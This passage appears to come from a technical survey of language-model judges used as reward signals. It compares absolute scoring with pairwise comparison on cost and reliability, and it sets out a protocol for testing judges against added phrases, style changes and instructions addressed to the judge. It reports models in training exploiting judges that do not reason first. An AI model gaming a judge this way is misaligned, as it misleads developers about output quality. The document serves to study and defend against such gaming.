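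*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes an NVIDIA pipeline that combines the two formats. The judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that NVIDIA trained further, reads two responses together. It scores each for helpfulness from 1 to 5, then ranks the pair on a scale from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). The model in training writes 16 responses to each prompt. The pipeline arranges them in a circle and compares each with the next, so every response appears once first and once second. A response's reward is its average score from those two comparisons.

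If the two scores are equal, the pipeline adjusts them according to the ranking. The ranking scale has no middle value, so with whole-number rankings the adjusted scores always differ by at least one point. A judge's slight preference for one style could therefore turn a tie into a clear difference in reward. The pipeline also lowers the reward of responses that are long for their group, which should offset some of a judge's preference for wordiness. NVIDIA reports that responses became 30% less verbose without losing accuracy.

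It is unclear whether scoring a response while seeing a competing one has the weaknesses of absolute scoring, pairwise comparison or both. NVIDIA did not report testing this format with added phrases or changes of style.

### What comparisons cost

Cost is the main reason NVIDIA used a circle. The table shows the number of judge calls for 16 responses to one prompt.

| Method | Judge calls |
|---|---|
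| Score each response once | 16 |
| Compare each response with the next in a circle | 16 |
| Compare every response with one of the 16, in both orders | 30 |
| Compare every pair in one order | 120 |
| Compare every pair in both orders | 240 |

The third method, from *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), draws one response at random and compares all the others with it. For 16 responses, this cuts the number of calls from 240 to 30. *IRPM* (2026) describes a knockout tournament, which needs computation roughly proportional to n log n for n responses, rather than the n² needed to compare every pair.

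Sampling opponents makes rewards depend on luck. Suppose a response would beat 60% of its rivals. If it meets two of them at random, it loses both comparisons about 16% of the time and looks like one of the worst in the group. If all responses face the same opponent and it is very weak, they may all beat it, and verdicts that record only a win or a loss then give training no way to distinguish them. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), also from NVIDIA, went back to comparing every pair to get a better training signal.

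Each comparison call also uses more tokens than a scoring call, because its prompt contains two responses. In Landesberg's test with GPT-4.1-mini, comparing every pair of four responses took 1.5 times as many calls as scoring them, but 2.4 times as many tokens. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that training with comparisons took about six times as long as training with scores on the same hardware.

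That study found the same pattern in both formats. Models exploited judges that did not reason before their verdicts, while models trained with reasoning judges were rated highly by a separate "gold-standard" judge. That judge was also a language model, so the result doesn't prove that the responses improved, but it suggests that a team with a limited budget should compare the benefit of a better judge with that of a more expensive format.

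### Testing both formats on the same judge

Published results come from particular judges and prompts, so a team has to test its own. The following test combines the strengths of the experiments by Raina and colleagues and Tripathi and colleagues:

1. Take prompts and responses from the pipeline. Have people decide which response in each pair is better, and sort the pairs into equal, close and distant ones.
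2. Set some pairs aside, and don't use them while writing the judging prompts or choosing manipulations.
3. Write prompts for the two formats that state the same criterion in similar words. Allow ties in comparisons, and show each pair in both orders.
4. Manipulate the worse response in each pair, or either response in an equal pair. Use the same restyled text in both formats. For added phrases, also choose a separate phrase for each format, with the same word limit and the same number of trial verdicts.
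5. Include a neutral rewrite that should make no difference, and compare some responses with themselves.
6. Record the decision the pipeline would make before and after each manipulation, and break ties as the pipeline does.

The basic test takes two judge calls per pair in either format. Absolute scoring uses one call for each response, and pairwise comparison uses one for each order of the two responses.

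Testing a judge separately on close and distant pairs keeps the easy cases from hiding a weakness on the close ones. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad response to each prompt, the correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference rose from 0.47 to 0.82, and recovery rose from 21.0% to 67.2%, even though the judge was no better at choosing between good responses.

Testing on held-out pairs matters because a judge can look much better on the cases used to adjust it than on new ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes developers who adjusted a judge's prompt until it matched human labels 80% of the time on 15 test cases. On the full set of 54 code repositories, the same prompt matched them only 51.9% of the time.

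The common measure is the change in how often the pipeline chooses the worse response:

decision shift = chance of choosing the worse response after manipulation − chance before

Suppose that out of 100 close pairs, the worse response wins 10 and ties 20. If the pipeline breaks ties at random, it chooses the worse response 20% of the time. After the manipulation, the worse response wins 20 and ties 30, so the pipeline chooses it 35% of the time. The decision shift is 15 percentage points, while counting only outright wins would give 10. The team should then subtract the shift that the neutral rewrite causes.

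The same measure works for other uses of the verdict. For a filter, it is the change in the share of bad responses that pass, and for best-of-n selection, it is the change in how often the pipeline picks the manipulated response from all n candidates.

The test is more precise with more pairs. With 200 close pairs, a measured rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, compared with about 11 points for 50 pairs. A small test can detect a difference as large as the one Tripathi and colleagues found (35% versus 9%), but it can't rule out a smaller one.

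Comparing a response with itself exposes position bias, because any verdict except a tie is wrong. In tests by Gondara and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B returned a tie in 99.6% of such comparisons, but Nemotron did so in only 42.3%. For other pairs, the frequency of ties depends on the task as well as the judge. Tripathi and colleagues saw few ties even between equally good responses, while *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports ties in about 24% to 45% of comparisons between search results of different quality.

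### When the two formats disagree

A team that runs both formats can send the cases where the formats disagree to human reviewers. The kind of disagreement may also suggest a cause. If a response scores much higher than another but loses the comparison regardless of which is shown first, an added phrase may have inflated its score. If two responses score the same but one wins in both orders, a change of style may have decided the comparison, or the scale may be too coarse to show a real difference. These interpretations follow from the experiments on phrases and style, but nobody appears to have tested them as a way to find manipulated responses.

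Two studies offer some indirect support for treating disagreement between a judge's scores and its comparisons as a warning. Feng and colleagues use agreement between the two as one measure of the judge's reliability. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, many questions with almost no gap in average score also had unstable comparisons. Neither study tested whether human reviewers would find more errors in cases where the formats disagreed.

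Reviewing every disagreement would often be impractical, since GPT-5-Chat's scores and comparisons disagreed on more than half of close pairs. Feng and colleagues also found that people were inconsistent on the harder cases, and estimated that repeating the study's consistency checks with people would cost about $82,000 and take 100 days. A team can reduce the load by reviewing only cases where the higher-scoring response loses the comparison in both orders.

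Landesberg tested several other warning signs more directly, measuring how well each identified the prompts where a more reliable judge would most improve the choice. Rechecking the quarter of prompts with the smallest gap between the top two scores achieved only 5% of the possible gain over random rechecking. Asking the judge for a range around each score and rechecking the quarter with the widest ranges achieved 26%. The spread of five repeated scores was about as informative as the width of the range.

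A judge's stated confidence can be a poor guide to whether its comparison is correct. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* reports almost the same average confidence for correct and incorrect comparisons.

Agreement between the formats doesn't show that a verdict is right, because some manipulations work on both. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), a study of judge panels, found errors even where the judges agreed strongly. It identified risky verdicts better when it also measured how much verdicts changed after small alterations to the input. A team should therefore have people review a random sample of the cases where the formats agree. If reviewers find errors as often in that sample as in cases where the formats disagree, disagreement isn't working as a warning of errors.

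### Matching the format to the use

The last column of this table separates choices that rest on experiments from those that extend the results to an untested use.

| Use of the verdict | Likely manipulation | Format to try first | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling pairs | Short added phrases | Comparison in both orders | Experiment on one small judge (Raina and colleagues) |
| Labelling pairs | Confident, wordy or flattering style | Scores, or comparison after separate analysis of each response | Experiments; four open judges for scores (Tripathi and colleagues) |
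| Labelling pairs | Instructions addressed to the judge | Neither alone; screen the responses first | Experiments show both formats are weak; screening is an inference |
| Filtering by a cut-off | Short added phrases | Scores, then comparison with an acceptable answer | Inference |
| Filtering by a cut-off | Change of style | Scores, with anchors to detect drift | Inference |
| Choosing the best of several | None expected | Whichever does better in the team's own test | Experiments, with conflicting results (Landesberg) |
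| Choosing the best of several | Short added phrases | Scores for a shortlist, then comparison in both orders | Inference |
| Rewarding solutions to mathematics problems | Errors of the judge that training finds | Verdicts on single solutions, with a critique | Experiment, but only a preliminary run for the format (Kenton and colleagues) |
| Rewarding generated images | Errors of the judge that training finds | Comparison | Experiment, but the reward model changed along with the format |
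| Rewarding open-ended writing | Errors of the judge that training finds | Scores from a judge that reasons first | Experiment for the reasoning and the cost; inference for the format |
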